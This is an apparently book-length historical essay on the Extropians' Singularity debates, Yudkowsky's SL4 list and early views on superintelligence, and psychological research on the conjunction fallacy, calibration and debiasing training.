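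The two groups differed over whether a transhumanist also had to believe in free markets, but "split" slightly overstates the division. They shared members and argued on the same mailing lists. More and Morrow both helped draft the declaration, and More thanked Bostrom that same year for comments on the Extropian principles.

James Hughes, a sociologist who later became the association's executive director, argued in his 2002 essay *The Politics of Transhumanism* that anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets should replace the state, was holding the movement back. He traced its influence to the culture of the early internet, whose users were mostly white, male, affluent and American. He thought transhumanists needed to commit to liberal democracy instead, and to support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and available to people who weren't rich. Otherwise, he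 argued, the public would side with those who wanted to ban them.

Hughes's argument was largely about winning support, which is one reason critics could later treat the talk of safety as partly a rebranding. It also concerned drugs, implants and genetic engineering much more than AI, and a person could accept all of it and still see no danger in a superintelligence. But Hughes made it easier for transhumanists to ask for regulation. The principles of 1996 had left self-experimentation to the individual, and More had vigorously rejected state interference.

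### Arguing about Vinge

Subscribers tested ideas against each other on the e-mail list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a searchable copy of the archive with about 130,000 messages, later expanded to 256,000. In August 1996 Tim Freeman complained that anything of value from the unarchived early years was "essentially lost". He saw an advantage in the old arrangement, though, since people could speak with some confidence that their views wouldn't reach their employers. Max More denied there had been any secrecy and suggested that old subscribers repost their best messages.

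In September 1998 Hanson tried to get the list to examine Vernor Vinge's claims about the Singularity properly. He thought that discussions of the subject kept failing because many people expected huge, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why, so he asked everyone to stick to what Vinge had written. He forwarded Vinge's replies, and later published a selection of the messages with longer comments from writers, scientists and subscribers. He found two claims in Vinge's work: that smarter minds would produce still smarter minds ever faster, and that people could know nothing about the world after that.

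The most coherent argument Hanson could find for the first claim was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who supposed that human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers and that computers then take over the research. At double speed they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The periods 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite. Hanson replied that if this were right, doubling the number of people in computer research would halve the time to the next doubling, and nobody expected that. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback and that the scenario "does not describe a plausible situation". He still held that once technology can improve intelligence, the record of human progress is no guide to how fast progress will be.

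Hanson illustrated his general objection with an engineer who repeatedly works on becoming 1 percent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes slightly less time than the last. An infinite number of rounds would then fit into 101 months if the first took one month. But if each round is also 1 percent harder than the last, every round takes a month, and the engineer improves at a steady 1 percent a month. Hanson thought tasks usually do get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Computers had already made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up chip progress, because "their design tasks got harder".

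This addresses the premise Good left unstated, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects an intelligence explosion. But Hanson's evidence is limited because it comes from engineers, students and factory workers with ordinary human brains, while Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when the minds doing the work are no longer ordinary human ones.

Hal Finney took a position between them. He suggested that computers might do little for progress while they supplied a small share of the world's thinking, and a great deal once they supplied most of it. Hanson calculated that if total computing power kept growing at its usual rate and dominated the economy, output might double every two years, or grow by about 41 percent a year. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but Hanson doubted that it was fast enough to match what Vinge had described. Max More also expected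 "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace these allowed.

Finney also attacked the second claim, that humans could understand posthumans no better than an insect understands us. He pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, and that humans are among the large animals that try to catch them. Even with a crude picture of the world, an insect can correctly predict the few things about people that matter to it. People might likewise predict a few important things about minds far beyond their own.

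Bostrom saw that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has any reason to try to make it go well, because no action taken beforehand has a foreseeable effect. But he thought people could predict a good deal. In his view, a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, its makers would be able to influence those values, and it would not replace them with nobler ones as it became more intelligent. There was "nothing implausible", he wrote, about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He added that it was hard to see why anybody would build one, and that unintended values would require "a serious mistake". The passage contains much of the later worry about AI, though Bostrom gave the park-bench example only in brackets and did not pursue it.

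Vinge replied that his point came down to two statements: people will plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues, and progress after that will be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. The second statement was much weaker than his earlier writing, which had described a "completely unknowable" future. He thought a very sudden change was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that no Singularity would happen because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", but complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

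The subscribers knew how little they had settled, and some joked about it. Mitchell Porter announced that he had discovered the truth about the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. Yudkowsky retold the debate in the style of the King James Bible, with each prophet seeing the Singularity through his own profession and many having "an amateur grasp of the others' fields". The criticism was fair. Members could quickly find the weak step in an argument, but they had no experiments to run, and nobody was responsible for reaching a conclusion.

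Some of the work lasted anyway. People still use the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" from Vinge's message for fast and slow transitions to superintelligence. Hanson and Yudkowsky repeated their disagreement ten years later, at much greater length. Wei Dai, a cryptographer on the list, later posted on LessWrong and kept an index of the old messages. Finney also went on to contribute to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

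### SL4 and the shock levels

Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4, in 2001. The name is short for "shock level four" and comes from a scale he published in 1999, which sorts people by the most extreme technology they can consider calmly.

| Level | What the person can take calmly | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | Most of the public |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Technology enthusiasts |
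| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Building things atom by atom, human-level AI, copying a mind into a computer | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, superintelligence, the end of life as we know it | People who want to bring the Singularity about |

The scale came with a rule of thumb that you can introduce people to ideas one level above their own, but ideas two levels above will probably frighten them. Under this rule, someone still getting used to virtual reality may be able to discuss medical immortality but should not hear about mind copying yet.

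Yudkowsky named the list after the top level of his scale to tell newcomers what ideas they had to be comfortable with before they joined. Subscribers could then discuss what a superintelligence would do, and how to build a safe one, without first persuading each newcomer that the subject wasn't absurd. But the scale didn't distinguish between people who balked at an idea out of fear and people who balked because it was wrong. Hanson, for example, found the notion of superhuman minds ordinary but doubted an intelligence explosion on economic grounds. Outsiders with similar doubts had little reason to join a list named after the thing they doubted, so agreement on SL4 was weaker evidence than agreement on a list that anyone might join.

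The scale also placed the Extropians one step below the new list, so people who had thought of themselves as the most daring futurists could now count as too conservative.

### The forecasts of 1995

In 1995 seven futurists in the Extropians' circle, including Nick Szabo and Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous, predicted when some of the technologies they hoped for would arrive, such as indefinite lifespans and machines that reproduce themselves by consuming asteroids. Drexler's predictions were the least accurate. He expected that by 2026 people would have complete molecular assemblers (machines that build almost anything atom by atom), be reviving frozen patients and copying minds into computers, and have moved a substantial part of the economy off Earth. As of December 2026, none of this has happened.

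Drexler's defenders say he will have been wrong only by a factor of two if the missing technologies all arrive in the next thirty years. They also point to his 1986 prediction of a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, which the web fulfilled. One critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of the missing technologies arrives in thirty years. The defence isn't unreasonable for a forecast about what is possible, but it doesn't help people who planned around the dates, such as those who hoped a technology due in 2026 would let them escape death and who may not live until 2056.

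Some subscribers warned at the time that dated predictions could be badly wrong. A 1996 message, *PREDICTION*, discussed an old article by the writer G. Harry Stine, who had criticised science fiction for its lack of imagination. One illustration showed a couple dining in a lunar colony, with a view of a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf area. The message recommended the article to anyone who liked to attach dates to the Singularity. A few months later, in the thread *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, one subscriber dismissed the space travel in the film *2001* as wild optimism that wasn't based on actual trends. Another answered that the trends had been just as bad, because anyone in 1970 who plotted the greatest speed or height reached by a human being and extended the curve would have put people at Jupiter by 2000. The person who replied to this still thought that Yudkowsky's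 date of 2008 for the first steps was "not so far off".

In his comment on Vinge, Alexander Chislenko suggested that clever people keep extrapolating growth curves because, at any moment, people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, which is where the excitement is. They had extrapolated population and then energy use, he said, and both curves had flattened. They then extrapolated the expansion into space, but moved on to computer memory and speed before that curve could flatten too. He had once done a similar extrapolation with his son, working out how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

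The record is a reason to distrust the Extropians' predicted dates and, to a lesser degree, their judgement of what is difficult. The host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, who joined the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s, used to find its timelines "unrealistically optimistic", but he says recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful about rapid change.

### What later writers could take for granted

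The Extropians treated the mind as an activity of the nervous system, as *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* describes it. If that is right, other hardware could in principle carry on the same activity. Vinge told the list that copying a human mind into a computer "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments" against machines matching people, because nobody would have to work out how to program intelligence. Running faster than a brain would be enough to make the copy at least weakly superhuman.

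The mailing lists also made it normal to discuss very strange futures in detail. Subscribers argued matter-of-factly about how fast an economy of copied minds would grow. This openness let them notice consequences that more respectable thinkers would have been too embarrassed to explore, but it also let them spend years on far-fetched ideas such as asteroid eaters.

In More's first principle, people live indefinitely and fill the universe. Bostrom, in his comment on Vinge, expected a superintelligence to spread outwards in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In 1998 these were reasons for excitement. But the same forecasts also give anyone who multiplies a probability by what is at stake much more to fear, because a catastrophe would destroy that whole future along with everyone now alive.

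When Yudkowsky and Bostrom changed their emphasis, they had readers who already accepted most of their premises. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces rationalism, cryptocurrencies, effective altruism and modern AI philosophy back to this one list. The readers disagreed about what followed from those premises, and they still do. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a debate that reunited More and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky held that advanced AI is a major threat to human existence, while other participants thought failing to build it was the greater danger.

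## Research on biased judgement and the attempt to correct it

The psychologists missing from Max More's reading lists studied how people judge everyday matters, and had no particular interest in the future. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began publishing together in the early 1970s, thought that people seldom work out a probability and instead use the answer to an easier question. To judge how likely something is, people may ask how closely it fits a familiar type (representativeness) or how easily examples come to mind (availability). Tversky and Kahneman called these shortcuts heuristics. They often work, because common things also tend to be typical and easy to recall. When they fail, the errors are predictable, and psychologists call these systematic errors biases.

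Such errors are hard to prove, because nobody can look up the correct probability that a stranger works in a bank. Researchers therefore looked for pairs of answers that can't both be right. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, gave a median of 4.7. The second group of words includes every word in the first, so it can't be smaller, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

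### The Linda problem

The best-known example is about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and clever. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Participants read this description and ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Five were filler, and the other three were that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both.

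Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89 percent ranked "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller". To see why this must be wrong, imagine 1,000 women who fit the description. Suppose 50 of them are bank tellers, and 40 of those 50 are active feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is then 5 percent, and the chance that she is both is 4 percent. Even if all 50 tellers were feminists, the two chances would only be equal. In symbols:

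P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller)

The last term can't be greater than 1, so the combination can't be more probable than "teller" alone. Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more probable the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice the problem once they saw both statements together. When people didn't, the researchers tried what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations".

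| Task | Participants | Share who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 undergraduates without statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 53 graduate and medical students with some statistics | 90% |
| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
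| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability did only slightly better than beginners when ranking eight statements.

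Experts made the same mistake in their own fields. Practising physicians judged that a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both shortness of breath and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91 percent of the physicians made the error. In 1982 the researchers tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14 percent for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average of 0.47 percent for the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The invasion made the story more convincing, although adding a detail can never make a story more probable. Yudkowsky later used this research to criticise vivid stories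 about the future.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these "biases" are sensible responses to oddly framed questions. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, or well supported by what we know. People also assume that a speaker who describes Linda at length has a reason for doing so. If the question is purely mathematical, the description is irrelevant, because "bank teller" is the correct answer whoever Linda is. A cooperative listener may therefore interpret the question in a way that makes the description relevant. One of Tversky and Kahneman's participants accepted the rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

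Gigerenzer also argued that people reason much better about counts than about probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had already found evidence for this. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. Of 147 students, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When they told other students that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, only 25 percent made this mistake.

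Other experiments are harder to explain by the wording of the question. One had no misleading character sketch and didn't mention probability. Students could win $25 by picking a sequence of colours that then came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Two of the options were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, so nobody should prefer the longer. Yet 65 percent of the students who played for real money chose it, presumably because the extra green made it seem more typical of a mostly green die.

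Another suggestion is that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist" when they see both statements. But when each participant saw only one of the two, the feminist bank teller still ranked higher among the filler statements.

Researchers also dispute how much the conjunction fallacy matters outside the laboratory. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) offered participants mild incentives and found fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had. Errors fell dramatically when participants could consult each other, especially in groups of three. The three researchers seriously doubted that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions.

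Gigerenzer's account probably explains some of the very high error rates, but it doesn't explain the result with the die. It also gives people a practical remedy, restating questions in counts wherever they can. This is hard for a unique event such as a diplomatic crisis, and most questions about the long-term future are about unique events.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A person is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the things they call 70 percent likely turn out to be true. If only 50 percent do, the person is overconfident. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier studies in which weather forecasters were well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Forecasters predict rain repeatedly and find out within a day or so whether they were right, practice that someone predicting a technology thirty years ahead doesn't get.

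Overconfidence isn't universal. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people predicted how accurately they would perform a task and then did it. Predictions averaged 5.5 percentage points below actual scores in one group and 11.6 points below in another. Warning these participants that "people are overconfident" would have made many of them predict less accurately. The researchers also measured the size of each person's error, regardless of direction. These errors can be large even when the average bias is zero, as when half of a group guesses 20 points too high and half 20 points too low. Training affected the size of people's errors but did not significantly change whether they leaned towards over- or underconfidence.

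### Bayes's theorem

Calibration tests whether people's probabilities match what happens. Bayes's theorem, also called Bayes' rule, is the formula for revising them. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease. A test detects 9 of the 10, but it also gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy people. In total, 108 people test positive, and only 9 of them are ill. A person who tests positive therefore has a 1 in 12 chance of having the disease:

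P(ill, given positive) = P(positive, given ill) × P(ill) ÷ P(positive) = 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 0.083

The starting figure of 1 in 100 is the prior probability. A positive result raised it more than eightfold, but the person is still probably healthy. People who conclude that they are 90 percent likely to be ill because the test catches 90 percent of cases have ignored how rare the disease is.

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes thought this calculation was a standard for all reasoning, including about scientific theories and unique events. He required that a number represent how plausible a claim is, that new evidence move the number in the direction common sense suggests, and that two valid ways of reaching a conclusion give the same result. Building on a proof by another physicist, Richard Cox, he argued that any method that meets these requirements must follow the rules of probability.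 Critics can reject the first requirement, because it isn't obvious that a single number can capture a vague belief.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about bets. Suppose Dan gives a 40 percent chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller and a 20 percent chance that she is a bank teller. By his own estimates, 40 cents is a fair price for a coupon that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller, and 20 cents is a fair price for one that pays $1 if she is a bank teller. If he buys the first coupon and sells the second, he is down 20 cents. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the payouts cancel. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, he loses another dollar. If she isn't a bank teller, neither coupon pays. Dan loses at least 20 cents in every case.

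But a person can follow all these rules and still be badly wrong. Tversky and Kahneman noted that probability theory "imposes constraints on the relations among" probability estimates but usually doesn't determine the estimates themselves. Jaynes believed that people with the same information should start from the same prior, while many other Bayesians allow their priors to differ. In the disease example, the prior comes from counting patients. There are no past cases to count for something that has never happened, so people can apply the theorem perfectly and still disagree enormously because they started from different priors.

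### Korzybski and the sceptics

People tried to teach clear thinking long before psychologists measured whether such teaching worked. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish nobleman injured in the First World War, wanted to prevent another. In *Manhood of Humanity* (1921) he argued that scientific knowledge grows exponentially while laws and institutions improve slowly, and that the growing strain between them leads to violence. His remedy, general semantics, was meant to train people to distinguish words from the things they stand for. He summed it up in the phrase "the map is not the territory", which LessWrong's writers later adopted. The movement dwindled in the decades after his death in 1950.

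The organised sceptics had a narrower aim. From 1976 an American committee of scientists, philosophers and magicians investigated claims about astrology, psychic powers and flying saucers, and published the results in a magazine. Its readers learned to ask for controlled tests and to suspect trickery. Neither movement produced good evidence that its followers reasoned better than other people.

### What was known about training by 2006

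Baruch Fischhoff, who had studied with Kahneman and Tversky, set out four levels of training in 1982. A teacher can warn people that a bias exists, tell them which way it pushes their judgement, give them feedback on their own mistakes, or add extended coaching. The least intensive methods did little. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) conclude that knowing about biases isn't enough to reduce them, citing work by Fischhoff, by Richard Larrick and by researchers on statistical training. A more active technique, asking people to consider why their first judgement might be wrong, did reduce several biases.

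Longer education had better results. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong and colleagues tested whether a statistics course helped students explain events in sport, such as why a brilliant newcomer often has a worse second year. An outstanding first season is usually due partly to luck, which rarely lasts. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports that the course increased students' use of this explanation by a little under half a standard deviation. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes another study, in which social science students improved at statistical reasoning between their first and last years of college more than students of the humanities or natural sciences did.

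*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) summarises early research as showing that training helped in specific areas but often failed on new kinds of problem unless it was extensive or people knew they were being tested. So when Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006, there was fair evidence that long courses with plenty of practice could reduce bias, but very little that reading about biases could.

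### Later trials

Results since then have been more encouraging, though mostly on tests that resemble the training. Morewedge and colleagues gave people one session with either a computer game or an instructional video. In the games, players made decisions, saw how biased they had been, and practised. The games reduced bias scores by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent at least two months later. The videos reduced scores by at least 19 percent at both points.

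Sellier and colleagues then tried one of these games on business students in Paris, who weren't told when they were being tested. In an ordinary class, the students had to decide whether a racing team should compete or withdraw. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and a student who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the 182 who had. This is a useful improvement, but most of the trained students still made the worse choice. The students had picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

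That experiment matters a lot because few others are like it. Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training, and only this one measured behaviour in a really different setting. They suspected that the students had learned a specific trick, looking for evidence against a hypothesis, rather than a better way of thinking. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that training substantially improves real decisions.

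*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), the largest review so far, covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Training had a small average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60 percent of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, so the true figure could well be lower. The reviewers wrote in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that overconfidence responded to good feedback and games worked better than lectures, but that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, "proved almost impossible to budge". Sellier and colleagues had reported reducing confirmation bias, so their experiment is worth repeating.

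Researchers have had more success with narrow skills. In *Adieu Bias*, most French speakers who received a short explanation of the conjunction fallacy and two other puzzles went on to solve similar ones, often with their first quick answer. In *Boosting debiasing*, which used repeated training, the gains were still present two months later. Kahneman said in a 2018 interview, quoted by PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making the promising path to overcoming cognitive bias*, "You can't improve intuition." These results count against his remark for puzzles of a familiar type, but they don't show that intuition improves more generally. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* provides some evidence of wider learning. High school students who had learned to avoid seeing false causes still did better six months later, on a task with a different setting and content.

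The biggest and longest-lasting gains came from a semester-long university class. Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students of critical thinking with 284 in other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, got students to commit to it, and then spent the semester giving them harder cases in which they tended to forget it. One rule was to ignore money and effort that can't be recovered. Before the class, students rated the strength of an argument that broke this rule at an average of 5.4 out of 7. Afterwards they rated it 1.4, while the students in other courses stayed at about 5.5. The class also helped with three other biases, but not with the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely), which few students had shown to begin with.

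Sixteen months later, the gains on all four biases were still large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations. But only 28 of the trained students answered the follow-up, and students had chosen their own courses. The follow-up used new questions in the same format as the old ones, and the students' former teacher was among the researchers who sent it, so the students were reminded to apply the rules in a way they wouldn't be in everyday life.

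## How Eliezer Yudkowsky went from hastening superintelligence to fearing it

When Eliezer Yudkowsky first made up his mind about superintelligence, he wanted people to create it as soon as possible. By his own account, he hadn't yet heard of Kahneman, though he later built his essays on reasoning around the research on bias. About six years later he believed that superintelligence would wipe out humanity unless somebody first solved a hard technical problem, a view he still defended in his 2025 book. He told the story from memory in a series of essays on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and asked readers not to make him reread his old writing because it was "too much pain". Much of that writing survives, so others can check his account against it.

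### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that as a teenager he read a passage by Vernor Vinge about the Singularity and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. On 18 November 1996, aged 17, he announced two web pages to the Extropians' mailing list in a message headed *Sites* (1996). One of them, "Staring Into the Singularity", offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The announcement is better evidence of his views in 1996 than the page, because he kept revising the page, and a commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version from before 2000.

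Tim Freeman objected within three days, in an exchange that Yudkowsky posted as *Interim purpose* (1996). Freeman thought people should maximise the probability of reaching the Singularity, even if that took longer. Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because civilisation might not last. Freeman also pointed out that nobody knew how to build a stable society of enhanced people, and Yudkowsky told him not to worry. Yudkowsky was more certain that superintelligences, which he called Powers, would be ethical than that the sun would rise the next day.

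Another subscriber feared that a machine with an IQ of 1,600 would find people so annoying that it would start Armageddon. Yudkowsky's reply, *SI* (1996), mostly quoted a clergyman who had calculated that the walls of Heaven were 396,000 times higher than the Great Wall of China. Yudkowsky apparently meant that the subscriber, like the clergyman, had scaled up something familiar. This is a good answer to the fear of an irritable machine, since irritation is a human trait, but it doesn't address the fear that a machine might not care about people at all.

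### The argument of 1997

On 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky explained to the list why he trusted the Powers. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A mind that asks what justifies each goal will give up crossing the room if a tissue is within reach. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to question all its goals this way until it found one that needed no further justification, and then act on it. If human life had an objective meaning, the Powers would know. If it had none, he wrote, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether they ground people up "for spare atoms".

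In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky set out the finished argument, which he dated to 1997. The argument works like the umbrella calculation in decision theory. The scores below are only illustrative.

| | Something is right | Nothing is right |
|---|---|---|
| Build a superintelligence | It finds out what is right and does it: 100 | 0 |
| Don't build one | People go on guessing: 10 | 0 |

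If the probability that something is right is p, building is worth 100p and not building is worth 10p, so building is better even if p is one in a thousand. The "nothing is right" column adds the same amount to both choices, so Yudkowsky thought he could ignore it. The argument also seemed to rebut anyone who warned that the machine might exterminate humanity. On his reasoning, they had to mean either that extermination was right or that nothing was, and neither was a reason not to build.

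The table goes wrong because "something is right" covers two separate claims. One is that some outcomes really are better than others. The other is that the reasons for them would move any sufficiently intelligent mind, whatever that mind wanted beforehand. People can accept the first claim and reject the second. A clever murderer may follow every step of the case against murder and remain unmoved. Separating the claims gives a different table:

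| | Right, and every intelligent mind would act on it | Right, but some intelligent minds wouldn't care | Nothing is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a superintelligence | 100 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Don't build one | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the three columns have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the machine in the middle column is one that doesn't care. Building then has an expected score of 60 − 200 = −140, and not building has an expected score of 6 + 2 = 8. With these scores, building is better only if the first column is more than eleven times as probable as the second.

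In 2008 Yudkowsky identified the same flaw, and added that he had treated zero as a special quantity. A column cancels out whenever both choices have the same score in it, whether that score is 0 or 100. He had also not defined "intelligence" or "meaning", because he thought his argument already covered the case in which life had no meaning.

The date of 1997 is only approximate, since much of the argument is already in the message of December 1996. In October 1997, in *Ethics and Morality*, Yudkowsky told the list that goals are true or false in the same way as opinions about the shape of the Earth, and that nobody, including him, knew which were true. The cancelling step appears in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where he wrote that a machine certain that all goals had zero value would go quiet, so he didn't need to plan for that case.

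On the subject of danger, Yudkowsky's later account conflicts more seriously with what he wrote at the time. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled assuming that any movement towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But in September 1998 he had told the Extropians that he was no longer sure ethical Powers would spare anyone. He was willing to accept "a painful death" for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He said his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 percent. He knew that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he didn't count that as a loss because he believed an ethical Power would do it only if it was right. A year later, in *Frequently Asked Questions About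 the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors".

### Whether intelligence determines goals

Nick Bostrom challenged the weakest part of this argument in February and March 1999, also on the Extropians' list. He wanted people to give superintelligent machines fundamental values that included respect for human rights. Yudkowsky replied that the machines would find their own goals by logic, "totally independent of what goals they start with", and said he had a formal result to prove it. Bostrom suggested, as a compromise, that people build in respect for human rights anyway and let the machines revise their values once they were wise enough not to make stupid mistakes. If there was an objective morality, the machines would then discover it. Yudkowsky said he could be happy with that outcome but worried that a machine might go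 insane if its built-in goals conflicted with the ones it worked out for itself.

The next day, Yudkowsky went further and called goals "entirely unnecessary" to a mind. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means "smart, purposeful action", which a mind without purposes could not take. A commenter on LessWrong's *Real meaning of life has been found* later asked about Yudkowsky's blank-slate machine, "If it has no goals, why is it even carrying out that calculation?"

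They also disagreed about whether anyone can rationally change a fundamental value. Bostrom said that people revise lesser values in light of more fundamental ones, but have nothing further to judge the fundamental ones by. Yudkowsky answered that people change fundamental values every time they change religion, as when a New Age believer becomes an agnostic. Bostrom replied that believing in the healing powers of crystals is "a mistaken factual opinion", not a value. Someone who stops believing in crystals may want to be healthy as much as before.

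Bostrom thought that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, a claim he later named the orthogonality thesis. The reasoning is that intelligence helps a mind find ways to reach its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. Philosophers can reject the thesis if they believe that anyone who fully understands a moral truth will be moved by it.

Yudkowsky had a fair point that learning can disturb goals. A machine ordered to keep a patient's four humours in balance would have to reinterpret that order once it discovered that humours don't exist. But his argument still fails, because it requires learning to move goals towards what is right, not just to change them. The independence claim is also limited, because it is about which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a harmful one.

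### The plan and the institute

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a project to pursue the interim meaning of life. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that somebody had to create a superintelligence before nanotechnology was used in a war. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote. He proposed a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person that would redesign itself until it surpassed people. To have it ready before such a war, he set a deadline of 2010 and preferred 2005.

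He thought a small team would need help with this. Volunteers would develop the basic program in the open, and companies would pay to improve it because it could find errors in their software. A non-profit institute would employ one or two developers at first, and he hoped it would later attract Silicon Valley millionaires. He wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI and, if that failed, to evade it, moving the project to Australia or China if necessary. He defined failure as anything that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity. By this definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone would not have been a complete failure, although he counted billions of deaths as at least a partial one.

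Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, and Brian Atkins funded it. MIRI (2024) wrote that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI "as quickly as possible", on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. This account matches the plan on speed and the 1996 messages on morality. But it makes the founders' view sound simpler and more comfortable than it was, since Yudkowsky had accepted by 1998 that a more moral mind might dispose of humanity.

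### The doubt that led to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's plan assumed there could be no legitimate conflict over the Singularity. If a superintelligence would do whatever was right, nobody had good grounds to prefer a different one. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he noticed a problem with this reasoning in 2000. Some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life had no meaning. He already had a reply to them, which was that if nothing is right, then respecting anyone's preferences isn't right either. But these people would still have a motive to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and this could delay his project even if life did have a meaning.

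He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the work and would probably prefer not to die in either case. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not end up regretting it. So he began working out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality, in case logic alone did not supply one. At the time he saw this as a small correction to a sound theory.

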